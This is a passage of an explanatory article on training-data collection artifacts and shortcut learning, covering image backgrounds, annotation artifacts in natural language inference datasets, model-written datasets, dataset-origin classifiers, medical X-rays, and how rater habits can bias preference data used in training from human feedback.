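# Training-data collection artifacts: how AI models learn them, how they affect values learned from human feedback, and how to audit for them

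## What a collection artifact is

A collection artifact is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how people gathered or labelled the data rather than from the task the data is meant to teach. Machine-learning models learn whatever regularities help them give the right answers on their training examples. If most of the cow photographs in a collection show grass, then grass predicts "cow" in that collection, and a model can score well by detecting grass. Every label may be correct, and the weakness will show only when the model is given a photograph of a cow in a different setting, such as a beach.

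In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave the name "annotation artifacts" to the patterns that crowd workers leave when they are asked to write example sentences. They also observed that an artifact doesn't make any single example wrong. The problem is in the sample, which has too many examples of one kind and too few of another, so someone who checks the examples one by one will find nothing to correct. "Collection artifact" is a wider term that also covers patterns left by cameras and recording sites.

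The intended task is what the dataset's designers wanted a model to learn to do, such as telling a cow from a camel by looking at the animal. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an artifact, or on some other incidental cue, and that works on data collected the same way. An artifact is a property of the data, while a shortcut is something a model learns, so a dataset can contain an artifact that a particular model never exploits. Animals take shortcuts too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were using the smell of the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell.

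### Why a held-out test does not expose a shortcut

Developers normally shuffle a dataset and split it into a training set, which they fit the model to, and a test set, which they hold out. The split helps them detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples, because such a model does badly on the held-out ones. But shuffling spreads the artifact evenly across both sets, so a rule that relies on it works as well on the test set as it did in training.

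To show this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when location no longer matched the category. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing the network on pictures from the same source can't show which rule it has learned.

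Shuffling also discards evidence that would separate a stable pattern from an accident of collection, as Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues argued in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). In their example, the original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the training and test sets of its popular descendant, MNIST, contain similar mixes of writers. This mixing removes the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

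A good held-out score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model will work well in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models several times with the same data and procedure, changing only details such as the random seed. The models scored about equally on held-out data but behaved differently on tests of the conditions they would meet in use. D'Amour and colleagues also describe a worse situation, in which the shortcut is the best rule for the held-out test. One skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower on held-out photographs. It would also have been more useful,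 because a classifier that helps with diagnosis has to work on lesions that nobody has marked yet.

### Cows and camels in numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about cows and camels, made exact here with invented numbers. Suppose a collection holds 500 photographs of cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 photographs of camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. The designers set aside 200 of these photographs, in the same proportions, as a test set. One possible rule looks only at the background and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand.

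| Photographs | Answer of the background rule | Number in the held-out set | Number in a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | cow (right) | 95 | 50 |
| Cows on sand | camel (wrong) | 5 | 50 |
| Camels on sand | camel (right) | 95 | 50 |
| Camels on grass | cow (wrong) | 5 | 50 |
| Total right | | 190 of 200 (95%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The rule scores 95% on held-out photographs from the same collection without using any information about the animals themselves. On a balanced set, where each animal appears equally often on each background, it does no better than chance. A second rule looks only at the animal and gets one photograph in twenty wrong because of blur or distance. It also scores 95% on the held-out photographs, so that test can't distinguish the two rules. On the balanced set, the second rule still scores about 95%.

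In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. A standard image network trained on this set reached 97.3% average accuracy when the test results were weighted to match the training mix, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Using the background alone would give 95% average accuracy, so the network had evidently learned something about the birds as well. Real models often mix the intended rule with a shortcut like the background, which makes the shortcut harder to detect from average accuracy.

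The few exceptions in the training set matter a good deal. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a network of the same type on Waterbirds and got a milder result, with accuracy of 93.6% overall, on a test set with balanced backgrounds, and 74.9% on the worst group. When they removed the exceptions, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst group. If a collector never happens to photograph a cow on sand, a model trained on those photographs also has no exceptions to learn from.

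Sagawa and colleagues added their artifact deliberately, but ordinary photographs produce similar errors. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of a commercial image tagger for three pictures of cows. For cows in a pasture, it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third picture, also by the sea, its most specific animal label was "mammal". The paper's main experiment is stronger evidence than these three pictures. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, and tested it on pictures taken on other days. Its error rate was 19% at the locations used in training and 41% at new locations in the same region, with the same species. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the rates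 to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new locations, so the scenery around the animal cannot be the whole explanation. Light and camera type also change from place to place.

### Three things that resemble artifacts

Some correlations in a dataset exist in the world and would appear in any representative sample, such as cows spending more time on grass than on beaches. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) call these correlations "world-induced" and distinguish them from "sampling-induced" ones, which data collection adds. Their example of a sampling-induced correlation is a photographer's signature that appears on pictures of waterbirds but never on pictures of landbirds. Many correlations are a mixture of the two. Suppose that 80% of cows are standing on grass at any given moment, but 95% of cow photographs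 show grass. The 80% is world-induced, and the photographers added the other 15 percentage points.

A model can learn a shortcut from either part, but the two parts need different fixes. More careful sampling would lower the 95% only to 80%. To reach 50%, the collectors would have to deliberately make the dataset differ from the world. Whether they should depends on the intended task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the designers wanted the model to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's features would be incidental. Researchers dispute which correlations count as artifacts, partly because a correlation without a causal link can still be stable and useful. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the correlation between the tides and the brightness of the night.

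Knowledge from pretraining can also be mistaken for a collection artifact. Most current models have already learned facts and habits from very large amounts of text or images before they are used with a particular dataset. If a language model names the capital of France without reading the passage that contains the answer, it is drawing on pretraining, not on a leak in the dataset. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for language models that pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. It calls a shortcut "acquired" if it comes from those examples and "instinctive" if the model had it beforehand. In one of the paper's instinctive cases, a model reads that Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99 and reports that Gates is the founder of Microsoft, although the sentence describes a visit. The examples in the prompt did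 not cause that error, though better ones might help with it.

Roder and Schweighofer found a similar case when they also tested CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, on Waterbirds without training it on that dataset. It scored 60.0% overall and 31.5% on the worst group. The Waterbirds training set can't have caused those errors, but an artifact in CLIP's own, much larger training data may well have. One way to find out whether a dataset itself contains a clue is to train a simple model on it from scratch, because any regularity that such a model exploits must be in the dataset.

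The last look-alike is a test item that the model has already seen. Developers who train on web text can include published test questions and answers without noticing. The model then recalls answers instead of working them out, which inflates its score, as an artifact would. Testing the model on new items distinguishes the two. If someone photographs another 200 cows and camels in the same way as the originals, a model that relied on recall scores lower, while one that uses the background rule still scores 95%.

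### From photographs to preferences

Much of the evidence on artifacts concerns annotators, images and questions. Annotators are the people whom researchers pay or ask to write or label examples, and their writing habits can reveal the label. An image's background, or a mark on a medical scan, can reveal where the image came from. A question's wording can suggest the answer before anyone has looked at the material it asks about. In each case, particular people or machines followed a protocol to produce the data, and the data carry traces of both. The data that developers use to shape the behaviour of language models are produced in the same way.

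Training on human feedback starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, the base policy. Developers give it prompts and sample two or more responses to each. Raters, people who compare or score responses, say which they prefer, and the record of prompt, responses and choice is called preference data. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score preferred responses higher, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly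 on the comparisons, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The procedure is now one part of a longer training sequence, and Lambert's book of the same title (2025) describes it alongside training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Preference data thus depend on who the raters were, what prompts they saw and how they worked. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the researchers, and not to human values in some broader sense. If raters short of time tend to pick the longer of two answers, the data will link length with approval, just as the photographs link grass with cows, and a reward model can score well on held-out comparisons by measuring length.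 A photograph can be checked for a cow regardless of who took it, but in preference data the rater's choice is itself the label, and nothing in the record shows whether the rater wanted the length or the content that came with it.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT had fitted only the people who trained it. In a preliminary experiment, raters who had produced none of the training data preferred its responses to GPT-3's about as often as the original raters did. This suggests that InstructGPT had not merely picked up the quirks of a few individuals. But the new raters were doing the same job for the same company, so the check is closer to a test on held-out data from the same collection than to a test on a balanced set. Ouyang and colleagues ask for studies with broader groups of users.

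## How annotators' writing habits reveal the label

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction), or do neither (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label, since nobody can say whether "The man is sleeping" fits a premise they haven't read. Yet in two of the largest datasets for this task, a simple classifier given only the hypothesis picks the right label far more often than chance would, because of how annotators wrote the hypotheses.

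### Writing to a given label

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Its premises are captions that earlier annotators had written for Flickr photographs. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses for that premise. About 2,500 workers produced some 570,000 pairs, an average of nearly 230 sentences each.

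The instructions set no minimum length, and most hypotheses were around seven words long, much shorter than the average caption. Workers were told on an FAQ page not to reuse the same sentence for many captions, which a few had done. Working faster raises hourly pay in this kind of job, so workers who want to maximise their pay have a reason to repeat a pattern that has worked before, as Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) note in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*.

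In this protocol, workers write each sentence to fit a label they have already been given. A worker who has a favourite way of writing something false will use it mainly for contradictions, so that wording becomes associated with the contradiction label. The labels themselves were mostly sound. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each pair in a sample of about a tenth of the data, and the majority label matched the original worker's assigned label in 91% of cases.

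*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a successor called MultiNLI, built with nearly the same method. Its premises come from ten kinds of writing and speech, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. Its 387 workers wrote hypotheses for 433,000 pairs, more than 1,100 each on average.

### What the workers wrote

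Gururangan and colleagues give an SNLI example in which one worker's three sentences show three common habits. In the premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men at a loading dock.

- Entailment (definitely true): "There are at least three people on a loading dock."
- Neutral (possibly true): "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."
- Contradiction (definitely false): "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

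For the entailment, the worker made the premise vaguer by turning the woman and the two men into "at least three people". Across the dataset, generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are especially common in entailed hypotheses, where they probably replaced specific words such as "dog", "guitar" and "beach". For the neutral sentence, the worker added a motive that the premise neither states nor rules out. Other neutral sentences add a purpose, a cause, or a modifier such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite". For the contradiction, the worker inserted "not".

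To find such words systematically, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The value is zero when the word is no more common under that label than elsewhere. They first added 100 to every count to keep rare words from topping the list because of a few chance occurrences.

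Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. In the SNLI sentences they counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. A third of all hypotheses are contradictions, so this is three times the share expected by chance, the highest ratio possible. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. SNLI's premises are captions of Flickr photographs, which mostly show people doing things, and an annotator can contradict almost any activity by writing that the person is sleeping. For "tall", 93% of occurrences were in neutral sentences.

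*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) points out that readers of these pairs treat a caption as a complete description of the scene. This unspoken convention partly explains why negation predicts contradiction so well. If the caption mentions a boy in a pool, "Nobody is in a pool" is easy to write and safely false. The link between negation and contradiction is weaker in MultiNLI but still present. Williams and colleagues found that pairs containing negation were contradictions 48% of the time, against about a third for the dataset overall.

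A hypothesis's length also helps predict its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. Adding a detail to make a hypothesis neutral lengthens it, while the quickest way to write something that must be true is to delete part of the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

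### Guessing the label without the premise

None of these words is common enough to reveal the label for much of the dataset by itself. To measure their combined effect, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the kinds of text used in training and 52.3% on other kinds, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

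These scores include lucky guesses. If we assume, as a simplification, that some hypotheses reveal their label completely and the rest reveal nothing, the classifier would get a third of the rest right by chance. A score of 67% would then mean that about half of the SNLI hypotheses reveal their label, and 54% would mean about three in ten for MultiNLI. Even these lower fractions are very large for a task that is supposed to require both sentences.

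Gururangan and colleagues then called the test examples that fastText got right "easy" and the others "hard", and tested three models that received both sentences. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because an example whose hypothesis gives away the label may also be easy for a model that compares the sentences properly. The best model must also have used more than fastText's clues to score 72.7% on the hard examples, since fastText got all of them wrong.

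Deleting the revealing examples can create a new artifact. If the designers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain in neutral and entailed sentences and become evidence against contradiction.

### Ten datasets compared

Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test, a partial-input baseline, on ten datasets. In two of them, SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote the hypothesis for a given label. In five others, including one about common-sense likelihood, people only judged existing pairs. Programs produced the other three by converting datasets built for other tasks.

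| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Examples | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written for a label | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | written for a label | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | converted | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | converted | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
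| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | converted | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The largest gains over the baseline are in the two datasets that people wrote on request, which suggests that the collection protocol matters. But those two are also by far the largest, and the four datasets with no gain are the four smallest, so the classifier may have had too few examples to learn from there. In MPE, at least, the word counts support a real difference, because even the most lopsided words lean only mildly towards one label. For example, 51% of the uses of "sitting" are in contradictions.

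The gains also have different causes. FN+ comes from a program that swapped a word in each sentence for a supposed paraphrase, and bad swaps often produced broken English, such as "That is the way the system creations". Ungrammatical sentences were usually not entailed, and the classifier seems to have learned this. This collection artifact came from the program rather than from anyone's writing habits. In SPR, the classifier could label "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false, which takes some knowledge of what the words mean. Poliak and colleagues put this in a different category because the regularity holds in the world as well as in the dataset.

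One response is to stop asking workers to write examples to fit a given label. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared the standard protocol with new alternatives, and hypothesis-only models did worse on the new data. But the paper warns that the lower scores may only reflect lower data quality. Noisier labels are harder to predict from anything, including artifacts.

### Individual habits and shared ones

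If every annotator had distinctive writing habits, a model could learn to recognise who wrote an example and then use patterns learned from that person's other examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested for this in MultiNLI and in two multiple-choice question datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They used BERT, a language model that was then close to the state of the art on all three.

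They first added an identifier for the annotator to each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could have been due to chance. Next they trained BERT to predict the annotator from the text alone. Its F1 scores (a measure combining precision and recall) were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA annotators, but stayed below 0.5 on MultiNLI.

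In the last experiment, Geva and colleagues kept some annotators' examples out of training. For each dataset, they chose five groups of five less productive annotators, tested on each group's examples, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on the random split for all five groups. On the other two datasets, it was lower for some groups and higher for others.

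A fall in accuracy could mean that the absent annotators wrote harder examples. To check, Geva and colleagues took each dataset's five most productive annotators, held one out at a time, and moved 10 to 30% of that person's examples into the training set. If difficulty were the only problem, a few more examples should hardly help. Accuracy on the person's remaining examples barely changed on MultiNLI, but it rose by 10 to 20 points in both question datasets, so there the model had lacked examples of that person's way of writing.

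MultiNLI therefore has strong artifacts but shows little dependence on particular annotators, probably because its workers shared the same habits. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test sets. For OpenBookQA, where 84 people wrote about 5,500 questions, this would have exposed the dependence on particular annotators. It would do little against habits that nearly everyone has, because new annotators would have them too. OpenAI's check of InstructGPT with new raters has the same limitation.

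### Where shared habits come from

Thousands of annotators may have developed the same habits because negation is the easiest way to write a false sentence, but they had also all read the same instructions. The SNLI instructions illustrated the task with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" for the true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for the possible one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for the false one. The first uses "animals" and "outdoors", two generic words typical of entailments. The second includes a purpose clause typical of neutral sentences, and the third creates a contradiction by replacing running with sitting. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the samples primed the workers. This is plausible, but they had no version of SNLI collected without the samples for comparison.

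In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, and identified the most common word pattern in the sample questions shown to workers for each one. On average, 73% of the samples followed that pattern, as did about 60% of the questions workers wrote. In Quoref, a dataset about what pronouns and names refer to, variants of "What is the name" rose from 36% of the samples to nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

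Such a match might only mean that the pattern suits the task. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten participants, all graduate students in the field, to write questions from instructions with and without samples. For questions about how long events last, 68% began with "how long" when the instructions included samples and 38% when they did not. For the Quoref task, the dominant pattern appeared in 32% of questions with samples and 8% without. The experiment is small, but the differences are large. The 38% figure also shows that "how long" is partly a natural choice, since those participants saw no samples.

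In question answering, such a pattern narrows the task but doesn't necessarily reveal the answer. When Parmar and colleagues trained a smaller version of the language model T5 only on examples that followed the pattern, its average F1 score was 55.9 on test examples that also followed it and 42.2 on the rest. A larger version scored 54.5 and 50.0. The instructions for natural language inference carry an additional risk because they give a separate sample for each label, so whatever workers copy from a sample becomes a clue to the label.

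### Sentences written by language models

All these findings concern text that people wrote, mostly before 2020. Dataset designers can now have a language model write the examples, which costs less and avoids tired or hurried workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) tested whether it also avoids the artifacts. They gave the SNLI workers' instructions, with slight changes, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, reached 72% accuracy on the human-written set and between 86% and 96% on the three model-written sets.

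The result comes from how often the models repeated themselves. Poor labels do not explain it. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each set by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of the human ones, though with only 84% of Mistral's. The models had not copied SNLI either, since their sentences shared few words with the human ones for the same premise. The table gives the most frequent "give-away" word for each label, meaning a word that appears under that label at least 80% of the time. Each set contains 133,629 hypotheses.

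| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | "Humans": 128 times | "tall": 418 | "sleeping": 1,747 |
| GPT-4 | "person": 11,764 | "to": 7,087 | "swimming": 16,281 |
| Llama 2 | "person": 22,264 | "Someone": 4,092 | "celebrity": 2,359 |
| Mistral 7B | "There": 16,707 | "be": 5,154 | "The": 38,491 |

About a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming, usually in the phrase "swimming in a pool", while about one in thirty of the human-written contradictions mentions sleeping. A simple classifier that used only the ten most informative words scored above 60% on every model-written set but barely beat the baseline on the human-written one.

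The models repeat some of the human annotators' patterns. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on human sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's, better than on new human sentences, so GPT-4 seems to use those patterns more consistently than people do. The models also share some new patterns, since classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked fairly well on the other models' but much less well on SNLI. The sample answers probably influenced the models' sentences too. "There", the first word of the sample entailment, predicts entailment in GPT-4's and Mistral's sentences but not in the human ones.

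The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in some respects. Each model wrote its whole set alone, whereas SNLI mixes the habits of 2,500 people. Each also handled every premise separately, with no record of what it had already written. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and did not filter the output. The three models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence of how repetitive current models would be.

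Gill and colleagues put more effort into their prompts when they had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets, CondaQA, which tests negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. They revised the instructions and filtered the output over several rounds. Researchers who compared the questions often preferred the generated ones to the human originals, but most of the models tested scored higher on the new versions. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.3 on the original DROP questions and 90.9 on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated text may contain systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human writing. They didn't run a partial-input test to check for such patterns, so the questions may just be simpler.

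A dataset supposedly written by people may also contain text written by language models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by language models, and about a third of those 44 cited close similarity between different workers' answers as a sign.

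Neither study measured whether such answers make labels easier to guess. But if many workers pass the same instructions to the same few models, their sentences should become more alike, and testing on new annotators would reveal even less than it did for MultiNLI. Of the 44 researchers, 57% had excluded suspect answers, and 14% had kept some in their data without treating them differently.

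## How photographs and medical scans reveal their origin

Images also carry traces of how they were collected. Photographers choose what to frame and which pictures to share. A search for a class name tends to return clear, typical pictures first. Each hospital has its own scanners and mix of patients. Any of these can leave a cue that a model uses as a shortcut.

### Telling datasets apart

Researchers can look for such cues by training a model to recognise which dataset an image comes from. Torralba and Efros tried this in 2011, in a test they called "Name That Dataset". If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the task would be impossible, but even the simple classifiers of the time did well at it. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Liu and He repeated the test with modern networks and much larger and more varied collections. Their main test used YFCC (photographs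 from the sharing site Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, an organisation that crawls the web).

Liu and He trained a network on a million images from each of three collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the right collection for 84.7% of them, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty researchers who tried the same task averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. They reported looking for people and scenery in YFCC, cartoons in CC, and products on white backgrounds in DataComp.

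The network had not simply memorised its training images. To check this, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorise which training image belonged to which sample, but it did no better than guessing on new images, because the samples had no differences to learn.

They also tried all 20 combinations of three collections out of six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% and was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four are the combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which both contain captioned images from Common Crawl, so collections gathered in similar ways are evidently harder to tell apart.

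### Content or image size

Such a network might rely on what the pictures show or on faint traces left by file processing. To find out, Liu and He blurred the images, added noise, changed the colours or lowered the resolution in both training and testing. Accuracy stayed between 68.4% and 81.1%, so they concluded that the network used more than these traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these changes did not remove an important trace left by the original size of the images, which differs between the collections. The networks take images of a fixed size, here 224 by 224 pixels, and shrinking a large photograph leaves different marks in the pixels from enlarging a small one. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to tell YFCC, CC and DataComp apart, then gave them computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. Images about 100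 pixels across are most common in DataComp, and images about 640 pixels across are most common in CC. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of the 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, and between 493 and 571 of the 1,000 made at 640 by 640 to CC.

The remaining tests used the real images.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images resized once, as usual | 84.2–86.5% |
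| Images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, then enlarged | 68.4–71.6% |
| Only the difference between each image and a resized copy | 88.5–89.4% |
| Images grouped by content, without dataset labels | 47.0% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images using DINOv2, a network trained to produce the same description for altered versions of the same image. They sorted these descriptions into three clusters and counted how many images fell into the cluster that best matched the collection they came from. The score was low, so they conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the earlier result suggested.

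The textures are good evidence that image size matters, because they contain no other clues. The 47% is weaker evidence that content matters little, because clustering sorts images by their largest differences and can miss a smaller but consistent difference that a trained classifier would find. Accuracy was also still about 70% after the double resizing, though some traces of the original size probably survived. Liu and He's network, trained on a hundred times as many images, still scored 78.4% on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. It is therefore unclear how much of the original 84.7% comes from content.

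Some of the difference between the datasets is in what their images show. Among the images that clustered correctly, those from CC mostly showed people, indoor scenes and clothing, those from DataComp mostly showed products, logos and text, and those from YFCC mostly showed landscapes, streets and vehicles. The size of an image is as much a collection artifact as its subject, because both depend on where the collectors found it. People are less likely to notice the size, since they usually look at the images after resizing.

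### How much models rely on backgrounds

A model that can recognise where an image came from doesn't necessarily use that information to name the object. Researchers have studied this most closely for backgrounds, the cue in the cow and camel example.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, on 50 photographs of each of 33 kinds of object. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection gathered from search engines. An image-editing model placed the object in each photograph against 20 different backgrounds, and CLIP had to choose among 1,000 class names. Its accuracy was on average 23.8 percentage points lower on the 33,000 edited images than on the originals. The drop was almost zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others.

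Agarwal and colleagues also pooled CLIP's answers for each background. For railway tracks, the most frequent answers were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". Only one of the 33 kinds of object was a train, so about 50 of the 1,650 pictures with a railway track should have contained one. The paper doesn't report how frequent these answers were, so we can't tell how strongly the tracks biased CLIP towards trains. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track, but answered "freight car" when the elephant took up less of the picture.

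The 23.8-point fall overstates CLIP's reliance on backgrounds, because the model also makes other kinds of error. To separate them, Agarwal and colleagues blocked groups of image regions in turn and measured which ones most affected CLIP's answer. They attributed 15.6% of its errors on the edited images to the background, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Confusion between classes that look alike, such as chimpanzees and siamangs, accounted for 43.7%. When they made the objects smaller, the background's share rose to 33.9%, presumably because smaller objects show less detail.

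Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the mismatch between object and background in small steps. This can show how the effect depends on the degree of mismatch, which replacing a background alone doesn't. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and pasted other objects into the empty scenes. For each scene, they ranked the possible objects by their distance from the original object, based on how similarly ten trained classifiers represent the two objects' classes.

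All 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the most distant pairings than for the closest. The decline remained when they allowed for the object's size and position and for visible edges around it. Accuracy followed a different curve when they measured distance by the meanings of the class names, so the finding concerns similarity as image classifiers represent it.

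Two further tests separated the object from its surroundings. With the object on a plain background, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. With the object removed, six representative models still named it 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. These models rely mainly on the object, but they also use the scene.

A misleading scene doesn't always prevent a model from detecting the object. Bersch and colleagues examined one network that divides an image into small patches. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the right class, but the final answer was wrong. In 98.7% of those cases, the right class was still among the network's top five answers.

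### When context is a legitimate cue

The lower accuracy on plain backgrounds also shows that context is useful. If an object on a railway track is too blurred to identify, "train" is a sensible guess, and a program that labels ordinary holiday photographs would make more mistakes if it ignored the track. But a railway company might want a camera that warns of animals on the line. Every picture would then contain a track, so the track couldn't help distinguish trains from animals. A model that favoured "train" because of the track would miss some animals. Context is a legitimate cue when the intended task allows it and its link with the label will still hold where people use the model.

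In medicine, this can be hard to judge from the image alone. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect five heart and lung conditions in chest X-rays, then tested them on images with parts blacked out. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible.

Some of the evidence outside the lungs is legitimate. An enlarged heart lies outside them, and fluid around the lungs can show beyond their outline. Pneumonia affects the lungs themselves, so detecting it without them is harder to explain this way. Yet networks trained with the whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out still detected pneumonia better than a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray. Sourget and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of shortcuts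 in the dataset.

### Predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays

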